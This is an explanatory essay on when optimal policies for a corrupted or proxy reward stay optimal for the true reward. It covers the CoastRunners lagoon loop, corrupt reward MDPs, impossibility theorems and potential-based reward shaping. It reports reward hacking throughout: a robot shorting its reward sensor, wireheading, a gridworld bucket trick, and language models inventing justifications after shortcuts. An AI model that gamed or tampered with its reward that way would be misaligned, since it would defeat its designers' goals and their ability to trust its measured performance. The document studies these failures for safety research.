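# When the optimal policy for a corrupted reward is also optimal for the true reward

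## The question and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers choose the reward to express what they want done. Often they can only measure an approximation of it, so the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be what they wanted.

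OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a much-cited case in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a video game where people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round and lost every race, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

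Better training would not have fixed this because, according to OpenAI, the loop earned more points than anyone can get by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later said of the same case that a bonus for hitting targets along the way had changed which behaviour was best.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) lists several examples from language models: a model rewarded only for a correct final answer may reach it by a shortcut and then make up a plausible justification, and models often ignore requests about format, length or language when the reward does not enforce them. All these cases involve two rewards. The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the observed reward, which many papers call the proxy, is the one the agent receives and learns from. The question is when the best behaviour under the observed reward is also the best under the true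 one.

### Policies, returns and visit counts

Theorists usually pose the question in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives the reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there, so the state must include everything about the situation that affects what follows. For the boat, that would include its position, its speed and which targets are standing.

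A policy specifies, for each state, the action the agent takes or a probability for each action. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

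An optimal policy has the highest return that any policy can have. There is always at least one, and there may be many. The regret of a policy is the true return it gives up, that is, the true return of the best policy minus its own. (Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "optimal" a little more strictly: the policy must also choose well in states that it never visits. The two senses differ only in those states, which could matter if someone later starts the agent in one of them.)

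There is a second way of writing the return that makes two rewards much easier to compare. Let the visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, then write the return $J$ of the policy under a reward $R$ as

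$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a) = \langle R, F^\pi \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. The visit counts depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward. The reward comes in afterwards, and linearly. One can therefore take the same behaviour and price it under either reward, and the gap between the two prices is

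$$J_{\text{observed}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \langle R_{\text{observed}} - R_{\text{true}},\, F^\pi \rangle.$$

An error in a state that the policy never visits adds nothing to this gap, while an error in a state where the policy stays forever can add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its own size. Errors in unvisited states can still affect whether the policy is optimal, because optimality depends on how its return compares with those of other policies, and these errors change the returns of policies that do visit those states.

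For example, suppose an agent starts in a state with three actions, which lead to states A, B and C. It then stays in the state it reaches forever. Each step, including the first, earns the reward of the state it ends in. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true rewards are 1 in A, 0.6 in B and 0 in C.

The policy of going to A makes the first move and then stays in A for a discounted total of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ steps. The first move and each later step give reward 1, so the return is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 10$. The same calculation gives a return of 6 for going to B and 0 for going to C. Going to A is therefore the only optimal policy, and the regret is 4 for B and 10 for C. If a policy picks its first move at random, its return is the average of these returns weighted by the probability of each move, so choosing A or C with probability one half each gives a return of 5.

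### A reward that has gone wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one component to the standard model. In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $c$ turns it into the reward that the agent sees:

$$\hat R(s) = c_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In most states $c_s$ may leave the number as it is. A state in which the observed and true rewards differ is a corrupt state. The agent learns from $\hat R$, while its regret depends on $\dot R$. One could equally write down two reward functions side by side and let the corruption function be whatever turns one into the other, as the paper notes. (Its conventions differ slightly from those above. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the state alone, and regret is a sum over a fixed number of steps,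 without a discount, for the worst case in a class of possible environments.)

The form can describe many kinds of reward corruption. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. The corruption function maps every true reward in the shower to 1 and changes nothing elsewhere. The boat race is an example of a design error. The true reward might be the boat's finishing position or its time, and the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. In wireheading, an agent takes over the channel that delivers its reward and sets the reward to the maximum, so the corrupt states are the ones in which it has done this. The form also covers an agent that infers its reward by watching a human supervisor and misreads one of the supervisor's actions as a wish to remain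 in some state.

Which policies are optimal depends only on the true and corrupted rewards and on where the agent can go, so the cause of an error makes no difference to this question. A broken sensor, a careless specification and an agent that tampers with its own reward are still different failures that need different repairs. Some researchers also distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward as written. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded its effects, and they regard the corrupt reward model as general enough for both.

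Corruption is a harder problem than ordinary noise. Most reinforcement learning methods can handle a reward that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because the errors average out over many visits. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption that the observed reward is right on average. Even if the boat circled its lagoon a million times, its average score per lap would not approach the zero that the designers would have given it.

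### Five grades of agreement

How closely two rewards need to agree depends on how someone intends to use the trained agent. The literature uses several standards, five of which are worth separating, because arguments about whether a corrupted reward is "good enough" often depend on which standard the writer has in mind.

- Same ranking: for any two policies, including policies that randomise, both rewards put the same one ahead, or both make them tie.
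- Same optimal policies: exactly the same policies come out on top under both rewards, whatever happens to the order below them.
- Containment: every policy that is optimal for the observed reward is optimal for the true reward, which may have other optimal policies besides.
- Overlap: at least one policy is optimal for both rewards, though others may be optimal for the observed reward alone.
- Small regret: the policies that are optimal for the observed reward give up little true return, whether or not any of them is truly optimal.

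Two rewards that rank policies the same way have the same optimal policies. Having the same optimal policies implies containment, and containment implies overlap. None of the reverse implications holds. Containment also guarantees small regret, because the regret is then zero. Overlap does not guarantee it, and regret can be small even when the two rewards share no optimal policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies errors in an agent's model of its environment rather than in its reward, distinguishes ordinal standards from cardinal ones. An ordinal standard concerns which of two policies is better, and a cardinal standard concerns how much better it is. Regret is cardinal, and the other four standards are ordinal.

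The three-state example can show all of this except strict containment, which needs a tie in the true reward. The true rewards stay at 1, 0.6 and 0, and only the observed rewards change.

| Observed rewards in A, B, C | Observed returns | Best policy for the observed reward | Its true return | Its regret | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | A | 10 | 0 | same ranking |
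| 1, 0, 0.6 | 10, 0, 6 | A | 10 | 0 | same optimal policy, different ranking |
| 1, 0.6, 1 | 10, 6, 10 | A, C or any mixture of them | 10 down to 0 | 0 up to 10 | overlap without containment |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 10, 12, 0 | B | 6 | 4 | no shared optimum, moderate regret |
| 1, 0.6, 1.2 | 10, 6, 12 | C | 0 | 10 | no shared optimum, maximal regret |

Halving every reward changes no comparison between policies, but a small error in one state can reverse a comparison even when the order of the individual rewards stays the same. Suppose the observed rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and only B's is wrong, too low by 0.1. A policy that goes to A with probability 0.55 and to C otherwise has a return of 5.5 under both the true and the observed rewards. Going to B has a true return of 6 but an observed return of 5, so it is better than the mixed policy but appears worse.

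With observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for states A, B and C, an agent that finds the best policy does exactly what its designers want, even though two of the three states are corrupt. But if the agent fails to find A and settles for the next best state under the observed reward, it chooses C and gets a true return of 0. B, the next best state under the true reward, would have given it a return of 6.

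Whether this counts as agreement depends on what the reward is for. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe as classical the view that two rewards are equivalent in an environment if they induce the same optimal policies. They find this too coarse as an account of a task. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, for example, the best route doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still for ever, and a designer usually cares about that. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that sharing the optimal policies is enough for someone who will compute an optimal policy, but that practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find one, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies.

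### Why ties make containment the standard to ask for

If the observed rewards are 1, 0.6 and 1, A and C tie. Going to A is optimal for both the observed and the true reward, so the two sets of optimal policies overlap, but going to C is also optimal for the observed reward. Training on the observed reward gives no reason to prefer A to C, so the choice depends on an incidental detail, such as the order in which the program lists its actions or its random starting point. The regret is 0 if the tie breaks towards A and 10 if it breaks towards C, so a fair coin gives an expected regret of 5.

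Overlap can also hold when the observed reward carries no information. If the observed reward is 1 in all three states, every policy is optimal for it, including the truly optimal one. Such rewards can arise in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, because a constant reward is consistent with any demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return such a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule, unless the designers add further constraints.

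Exact ties matter even if they rarely arise by coincidence, because some rewards produce them by construction. If a language model earns reward only for the final answer, then every chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the same reward, whether the reasoning is sound or the model made it up afterwards. Xu argues that this makes ties common in reasoning tasks. Breaking a tie by accident is also no better than leaving it. Xu proves that when a state has several optimal actions, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any chosen one of them the only optimal action, so the optimal policy can change abruptly while the values barely change.

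The three-state example shows how lopsided this is. Add 0.001 to the observed reward in C. The observed return of going to C rises from 10 to 10.01, C becomes the only optimal policy, and the true return of the optimal policy is now certain to be 0. Adding the 0.001 to A instead makes it certain to be 10. (Xu points out that designers can use this sensitivity on purpose, by adding a small bonus that breaks ties in the direction they want. That works if they know which of the tied behaviours is the good one.)

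So a user who cannot control how ties break needs containment, which holds exactly when every policy that is optimal for the observed reward has zero regret. Overlap is too weak, as the coin toss shows. Requiring the observed and true rewards to have the same set of optimal policies is slightly too strong. In the example, containment and equality coincide because A is the only true optimum. But suppose the true reward in B were also 1, and the observed rewards were 1, 0.6 and 0. The agent would then always go to A and have zero regret, even though the two sets differ because going to B is also optimal for the true reward.

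Some positive results take this form. A proposition in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) concerns a substitute reward designed to withstand a particular kind of corruption. If at least one truly optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, then any policy that is optimal for the substitute is also truly optimal. The paper describes this condition as very strong, especially when the environment is partly random.

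When the observed rewards are 1, 0.6 and 1.2, C is strictly best for the observed reward and worst for the true one. Tie-breaking therefore cannot help, and the regret is 10, the largest possible. The boat race was roughly like this, with the lagoon as C, and the 1.2 loosely matches the agent's 20 percent advantage over human players. (Everitt and colleagues do not allow a reward as high as 1.2, but dividing all the rewards, true and observed, by 1.2 would bring them into the allowed range without changing any ranking.) Only one state is corrupt here, whereas two were corrupt in the harmless case of 1, 0 and 0.6, so the number of corrupt states is a poor guide to the damage. One error that lifts a bad state above the best one does far more harm than two that only reorder the states below the best.

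An agent can miss the true optimum and still earn much of the true reward, so regret should be considered alongside the other standards. If the observed rewards are 1, 1.2 and 0, the agent goes to B. No policy is optimal for both rewards, but the agent still earns 6 of a possible 10. Whether its regret of 4 is small depends on the scale. Skalse and Abate divide regret by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies, which gives 0.4 here and 1 for an agent that goes to C. By that measure, a designer might reasonably prefer a reward that always leads to B over one that leaves the agent to choose between A and C at random, even though only the second shares an optimal policy with the true reward.

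### Four positions

Researchers have drawn four lessons from this situation. The most pessimistic is that no one can guarantee anything about an agent's true return without assumptions about the corruption. This rests on an impossibility theorem proved by Everitt and colleagues. Skalse and Abate take the more constructive view that, for a given environment and discount factor, one can state exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies or the whole ranking of policies. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues hold that agreement at the optimum is too weak a standard for agents that may never reach the optimum. They ask instead for unhackable rewards, meaning two rewards that never strictly rank two available policies in opposite orders. The fourth position is that designers should limit optimisation instead of seeking agreement, for example by keeping the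 agent close to a known reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this approach and defines reward hacking as earning less true reward than the reference policy.

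## The case that no guarantee exists without assumptions

Everitt and colleagues ask how well an agent can do if it knows nothing about how its observed reward relates to the true one. The agent can remember everything it has seen, randomise, and compute and learn for as long as it likes. It always observes its state correctly, and the corruption in each state never changes. They prove that even with these advantages, the agent's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst that any agent could do.

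### Mirror worlds

A world is a combination of a transition function, a true reward and a corruption function. The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. A policy here may depend on the whole history of states and observed rewards, so it describes how the agent learns as well as how it acts. Regret here is summed over $t$ steps without discounting, and a policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any possible world.

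Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi'),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds. The maximum on the right is the regret of a policy that does as badly as it can in the world where most is at stake. Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after the theorems about optimisation that David Wolpert and William Macready published under that name in 1997.

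The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take a world $\mu$ with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $c$. Its mirror $\mu^-$ has the same transitions, but its true reward and corruption function are

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad c^-_s(x) = c_s(1-x).$$

The mirror is also a possible world, because the class contains all such functions. The corruption function undoes the reversal, so the agent observes the same reward in both worlds:

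$$c^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = c_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = c_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

An agent that sees the same things acts in the same way, or with the same probabilities if it randomises. At every step, then, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Writing $G(\mu,\pi)$ for the expected true reward over $t$ steps, this gives

$$G(\mu,\pi)+G(\mu^-,\pi)=t.$$

Let $M$ be the most true reward that any policy can get in $\mu$, and $m$ the least. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in the mirror, where it gets $t-m$. The two regrets of any policy therefore add up to

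$$\big(M-G(\mu,\pi)\big)+\big(t-m-G(\mu^-,\pi)\big)=M-m.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. Any policy's two regrets therefore sum to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least half of $M-m$. Let $\mu$ be the world where $M-m$ is largest. Then $M-m$ is the greatest regret any policy can have, which completes the proof.

The three-state example from the previous section works in the same way, except that its discounted rewards add up to 10 instead of $t$. The true rewards in A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, so in the mirror world they are 0, 0.4 and 1. Going to A has a regret of 0 in the first world and 10 in the second. Going to B has regrets of 4 and 6, and going to C has 10 and 0. A coin toss between A and C has a regret of 5 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret for this pair. Across the whole class of worlds, the best policy chooses each state with probability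 one third, and its regret is about 6.7 in any world where one state is worth 1 and the others 0.

Everitt and colleagues explain the result with their household robot, which gets the maximum observed reward in the shower. If the robot stays there, it does badly in the world where the shower reward is false. It could bake cakes instead, but in another possible world the reward for cakes is false and the shower really is that good. Nothing the robot observes favours one world over the other.

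In this setting, an agent that ignores its observed reward can match the worst-case regret of any agent that uses it. Feeding a policy a constant reward instead of the real readings does not raise its worst-case regret, because the class already contains worlds in which every reading is that constant and the true reward is anything at all. Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random agent. That is slightly loose, since some ways of acting at random have a better worst case than others, but the idea is the same.

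In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested learning algorithms on the same problem the robot faces. One environment rewarded an agent at each step for the number of tomato plants that looked watered. The agent could water the plants by walking over them, or it could step into a bucket that made every plant look watered while the plants dried out. Leike and colleagues grant that the task may seem unfair or impossible, and ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution such as turning on a sprinkler. Across their environments of this kind, the two algorithms they trained learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. They expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference between the two.

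### Two corrupt states are enough

The mirror argument requires a lot of corruption. Unless a state's true reward is exactly one half, its observed reward must be wrong in at least one of the two worlds. So if no state has that value, at least half the states are corrupt in at least one world of every pair. Anyone confident that corruption is rare can rule that world out, and the proof no longer applies.

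Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that help the agent, the first of which is limited reward corruption. Under this assumption, the designers have made certain states safe, meaning that observed and true rewards agree there, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. A safe state might be one where the agent is back in the laboratory that built it.

The second assumption is an easy environment, which has three parts:

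- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- In every state it has an action that keeps it there.
- High true rewards are common. For every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of them, for example, must be worth at least 0.5.

The third part excludes environments where the only good state is impossible to find because its observed reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues admit that, outside toy problems, an agent can seldom stay in any state it chooses. They include the assumption partly because it strengthens a negative result. If an agent fails even under these conditions, the failure is hard to attribute to a difficult environment.

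They then consider two agents that start with a probability for every possible world and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. One maximises expected observed reward. The other, which they call the CR agent, maximises expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. It avoids a state if it concludes that the high reward observed there is probably false. This seems to be the right way to handle a reward that may be wrong, and some researchers have argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence.

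Yet for any number of risky states, and any $q$ of at least 2, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds that satisfies both assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step, in the long run, of

$$1-\frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|},$$

where $|S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. This is close to 1, the most that anyone could lose per step.

An example with five risky states shows the construction. From any state, the agent can move to any risky state in one step. It explores them all and observes rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in states 1 to 5. An agent that maximises observed reward then goes to state 5 and stays there. This is the right choice if no state is corrupt. But the agent would observe the same rewards in a world where the true rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Only states 1 and 5 are corrupt in that world, and the environment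 still counts as easy because the true rewards are the same five numbers in a different order. There, the agent gets 0.2 per step when it could have got 1, so its regret is 0.8, or $1-1/5$.

The construction has to corrupt two states to satisfy the rule that high rewards are common. If state 5 alone were corrupt and worth only 0.2, two of the five states would be worth 0.2 and none would be worth 1, which would break the rule.

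With 100 risky states instead of five, the regret rises to 0.99 although only 2 percent of the risky states are corrupt. An agent that picked a risky state at random and stayed there would do better in the worst case. The rule about high rewards guarantees it an average true reward of just over one half, so its expected regret per step is below 0.5. This is one reason some researchers favour quantilisers, which choose at random among high-scoring options.

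### Why the Bayesian agent fails

The CR agent can distrust state 5, but it can still choose the wrong state. Suppose it assigns probability $1-p$ to the world without corruption and $p$ to the world where the rewards of states 1 and 5 are swapped. Its expected true reward per step is then $1-0.8p$ in state 5, 0.8 in state 4 and $0.2+0.8p$ in state 1. If $p$ is below 0.25, it chooses state 5 and has a regret of 0.8 if the rewards are in fact swapped.

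A more suspicious agent, with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75, chooses state 4, which is worth 0.8 in both of these worlds. But the full class also contains a world with the same observations in which states 1 and 4 are corrupt and their true rewards are 1 and 0.2 respectively, so state 4 is a bad choice there. An agent suspicious enough to choose state 1, which has the lowest observed reward, fails in the world where nothing is corrupt. Whichever state the agent prefers, some possible world with identical observations makes that state worth 0.2 and another state worth 1.

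More experience cannot help. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each world by the probability of the data in that world. Two worlds $\mu$ and $\mu'$ with the same transitions and the same observed rewards give every history $h$ the same probability, so the ratio between the agent's beliefs $b$ never moves:

$$\frac{b(\mu'\mid h)}{b(\mu\mid h)}=\frac{b(\mu')}{b(\mu)}.$$

If the agent initially assigns a swap a probability of 1 percent, it will still do so after a million steps in state 5, because each visit gives the same reading. The agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so readings from other states can't contradict a false reading.

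The result for the CR agent requires that, in at least one of the worlds, the agent's beliefs after it has seen every state make one state strictly better than all the others. Nearly all starting beliefs satisfy this condition, though some highly uniform ones do not.

### How far the argument reaches

Both theorems evaluate a policy in its worst-case world, however unlikely that world is. If the agent considered every world and its mirror equally likely, all policies would have the same expected true return, $t/2$, and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. But hardly anyone holds such beliefs. In the mirror of an uncorrupted boat race, the designers want the boat to lose, and the score reverses all their preferences. A designer can reasonably consider that less likely than the score being roughly right.

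The same point weakens the case against the Bayesian agent. By construction, the CR agent has the lowest possible expected regret under its initial beliefs, a fact that Everitt and colleagues use in a later proof. If it gave the swapped world a probability of 1 percent, its regret of 0.8 there adds only 0.008 per step to its expected regret. The theorem is more damaging for someone who doubts those beliefs than for someone who shares them, because the agent will never discover from its own rewards that they were wrong.

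The worst case is still worth taking seriously. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are precisely the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. The boat went to the lagoon because a fault in the scoring gave it more reward there. This concern applies most directly to agents that maximise observed reward. A Bayesian agent could in principle allow for it by initially distrusting very high rewards, but someone would have to specify the right degree of distrust.

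Both results also depend on the class of worlds considered. The No Free Lunch theorem assumes that every corruption function is possible, including ones that no sensor fault or design error would plausibly produce. The second theorem shows only that both agents fail in some class of easy worlds, so they may do well in other classes.

Finally, the theorems limit what an agent can know, but an optimal policy for the observed reward may still be optimal for the true reward even if the agent can't know it. In the five-state example without corruption, going to state 5 is the only optimal policy under both rewards, so containment holds. The agent cannot tell this world from the swapped one, but its designers may be able to. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could see the boat catch fire, which the score did not record. The impossibility applies to designers only to the extent that they too have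 only the observed reward to go on. In that case, a high score is no evidence of good behaviour, however long the agent maintains it.

### The assumptions it calls for

Everitt and colleagues find their first theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward is effectively unconnected to the true reward. They take the theorem as encouragement to state precisely how the two are related. Their positive results all limit the number of corrupt states, and then either let the agent learn about the rewards of states it is not in or have it choose at random among high-scoring options. They considered assuming instead that the two rewards never differ by more than a small amount, but all their examples, including the shower, violate this assumption.

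A useful assumption has to rule out enough of the worlds that look alike to the agent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the condition, proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025, that the observed and true rewards correlate positively over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reversing the true reward reverses the sign of the correlation, so at most one world in each mirror pair can meet this condition. But the condition still allows the two-state construction, so correlation alone does not protect an agent that maximises the observed reward. In one example, 100 risky states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the true rewards are the same except that those of the top and bottom states are swapped. If the reference policy visits all the states equally often, the correlation is still about 0.88,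 but an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward has a regret of 0.99 per step.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* accepts that the general problem is impossible and assumes that the true reward is smooth. The designers give the agent information it lacked, a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by at most the distance between them. If two observed rewards differ by more than that, at least one of the states must be corrupt. The paper also assumes that corrupt states break this rule more severely than any clean state does, which lets an algorithm identify the corrupt states exactly.

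Other researchers make assumptions about when corruption happens. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) adapt a standard learning algorithm to a setting where, at each step, the agent sees an arbitrary number with some fixed probability and a noisy reading of the true reward otherwise. If that probability is low, most readings from any state reflect the true reward, so repeated visits do help. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) proves a limit on regret that rises with the total number of corruptions. This limit is useful when corruption is occasional, but a state that gave a false reading on every visit would add to the total each time the agent returned, and the limit would soon exceed the largest regret possible.

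*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* adds an advisor whom the agent can consult. The advisor must avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. These assumptions are enough to prove a bound on regret in worlds with corrupt states, but the guarantee then depends on trusting the advisor rather than the reward.

Everitt and colleagues also exclude the case where someone knows exactly how the observed reward relates to the true reward. The designers could then define a reward without corruption, and neither theorem would matter.

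## The case that exact agreement can be specified

The impossibility theorems limit what an agent can learn from its observed reward alone. Someone who can write down both the true and corrupted rewards faces the easier problem of determining which differences between them leave the optimal policies unchanged. Researchers have solved this problem exactly, first for changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment and later for changes that preserve them in one known environment.

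The question arose because designers often change a reward on purpose. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These additions can backfire, as they did when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, in work they described in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

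### Shaping that is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that cannot cause this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. For every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add the discounted potential of the new state and subtract the potential of the old one:

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \dot R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

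Here $\dot R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the observed one, and both may depend on the action and the next state as well as on the present state. This is potential shaping. (*Reward Shaping*, a chapter on the subject, credits Porteus with an earlier result of this kind, from 1975.)

The proof adds up the extra terms along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. The potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounts on the two match, so they cancel:

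$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent does not choose its starting state. The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount:

$$J_{\text{observed}}(\pi)=J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

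Both rewards give the same ranking of all policies, not just the same optimum, and every policy has the same regret under both. The argument doesn't use the transition function, so it holds in any environment.

A small example shows what the subtracted term does. An agent starts in state 1, from which it can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or enter the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal has a true return of 0.9, and moving between states 1 and 2 forever has a true return of 0.

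To encourage progress, a designer adds a bonus of 0.9 for each move from state 1 to state 2. Finishing now returns $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. But an agent that keeps going back collects the bonus on every second step, which comes to

$$0.9\,(1+0.81+0.81^2+\dots)=\frac{0.9}{0.19}\approx 4.74.$$

The best policy is now never to finish. Deriving the bonus from potentials of 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 at the goal fixes this. The bonus for moving forward is still $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, but there is now a penalty of 1 for leaving state 2. The reward for going back is $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$, and the reward for entering the goal is $1 - 1 = 0$. The discounted rewards for each lap of the loop sum to $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so looping returns 0 and finishing returns 0.9, just as under the true reward.

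The goal needs a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. Suppose state 2 had a second exit with a true reward of 0.5, and the designer gave that exit a potential of 1. Taking it would appear to earn $0.5 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.4$, which is more than the 0 from entering the goal. If the agent had to stay at the exit forever, it would lose 0.1 on every later step and the false advantage would disappear, but the episode ends before the agent incurs those losses.

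Adding the same constant to every reward can also change the optimal policy. It does not if the agent collects the constant forever, because the addition is then potential shaping with the same potential in every state. But if the agent in the example earned an extra 0.2 on each step until it reached the goal, looping would return 2 and finishing only 1.28.

### In what sense nothing else will do

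Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for a term that someone adds to the reward without knowing how the environment works or what the true reward is. Unless the term has the potential form, adding it changes the optimal policies for some combination of transitions and true reward, though not necessarily for all of them.

The reason is roughly as follows. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal, and let $D$ be the added term. To keep every policy optimal, $D$ must have the same discounted total along all the paths that the agent might be able to choose from a given state. If two paths had different totals, some transition function would let the agent choose between them, and $D$ would break the tie. Let $T(s)$ be the common total from state $s$. It consists of the addition on the first step plus the discounted total from the next state, so

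$$D(s,a,s') = T(s)-\gamma\,T(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with $\Phi=-T$.

The converse still allows other changes to be harmless in some environments. If the designer reduces the bonus from 0.9 to 0.2 and leaves out the penalty for going back, finishing returns 1.1 and looping about 1.05, so finishing is still the only optimal policy. But if an attempt to enter the goal succeeds only one time in five, and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2, trying until it succeeds returns about 0.84. Looping still returns about 1.05, so the agent does better by looping. A designer who did not know which environment the agent would face could not rely on this bonus, but could rely on the potentials, which are safe in both.

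Ng and colleagues assumed that, for all the designer knows, any state might follow any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that partial knowledge of the environment often doesn't make more additions safe. For example, the designer of a grid world may know that the agent can only move between neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves. This knowledge rules out most conceivable environments, but potential shaping can still be the only addition that is safe in all the remaining ones. The theorem requires only that, wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions might lead to them.

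### The exact condition in one known environment

The 0.2 bonus is safe when the goal always lets the agent in, though it is not potential shaping. In their paper on invariance in policy optimisation, Skalse and colleagues describe all such changes for a given set of transitions and a given discount factor. The two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

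$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\big]\;\le\;\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal in $s$ under the true reward. They call a change of this kind an optimality-preserving transformation.

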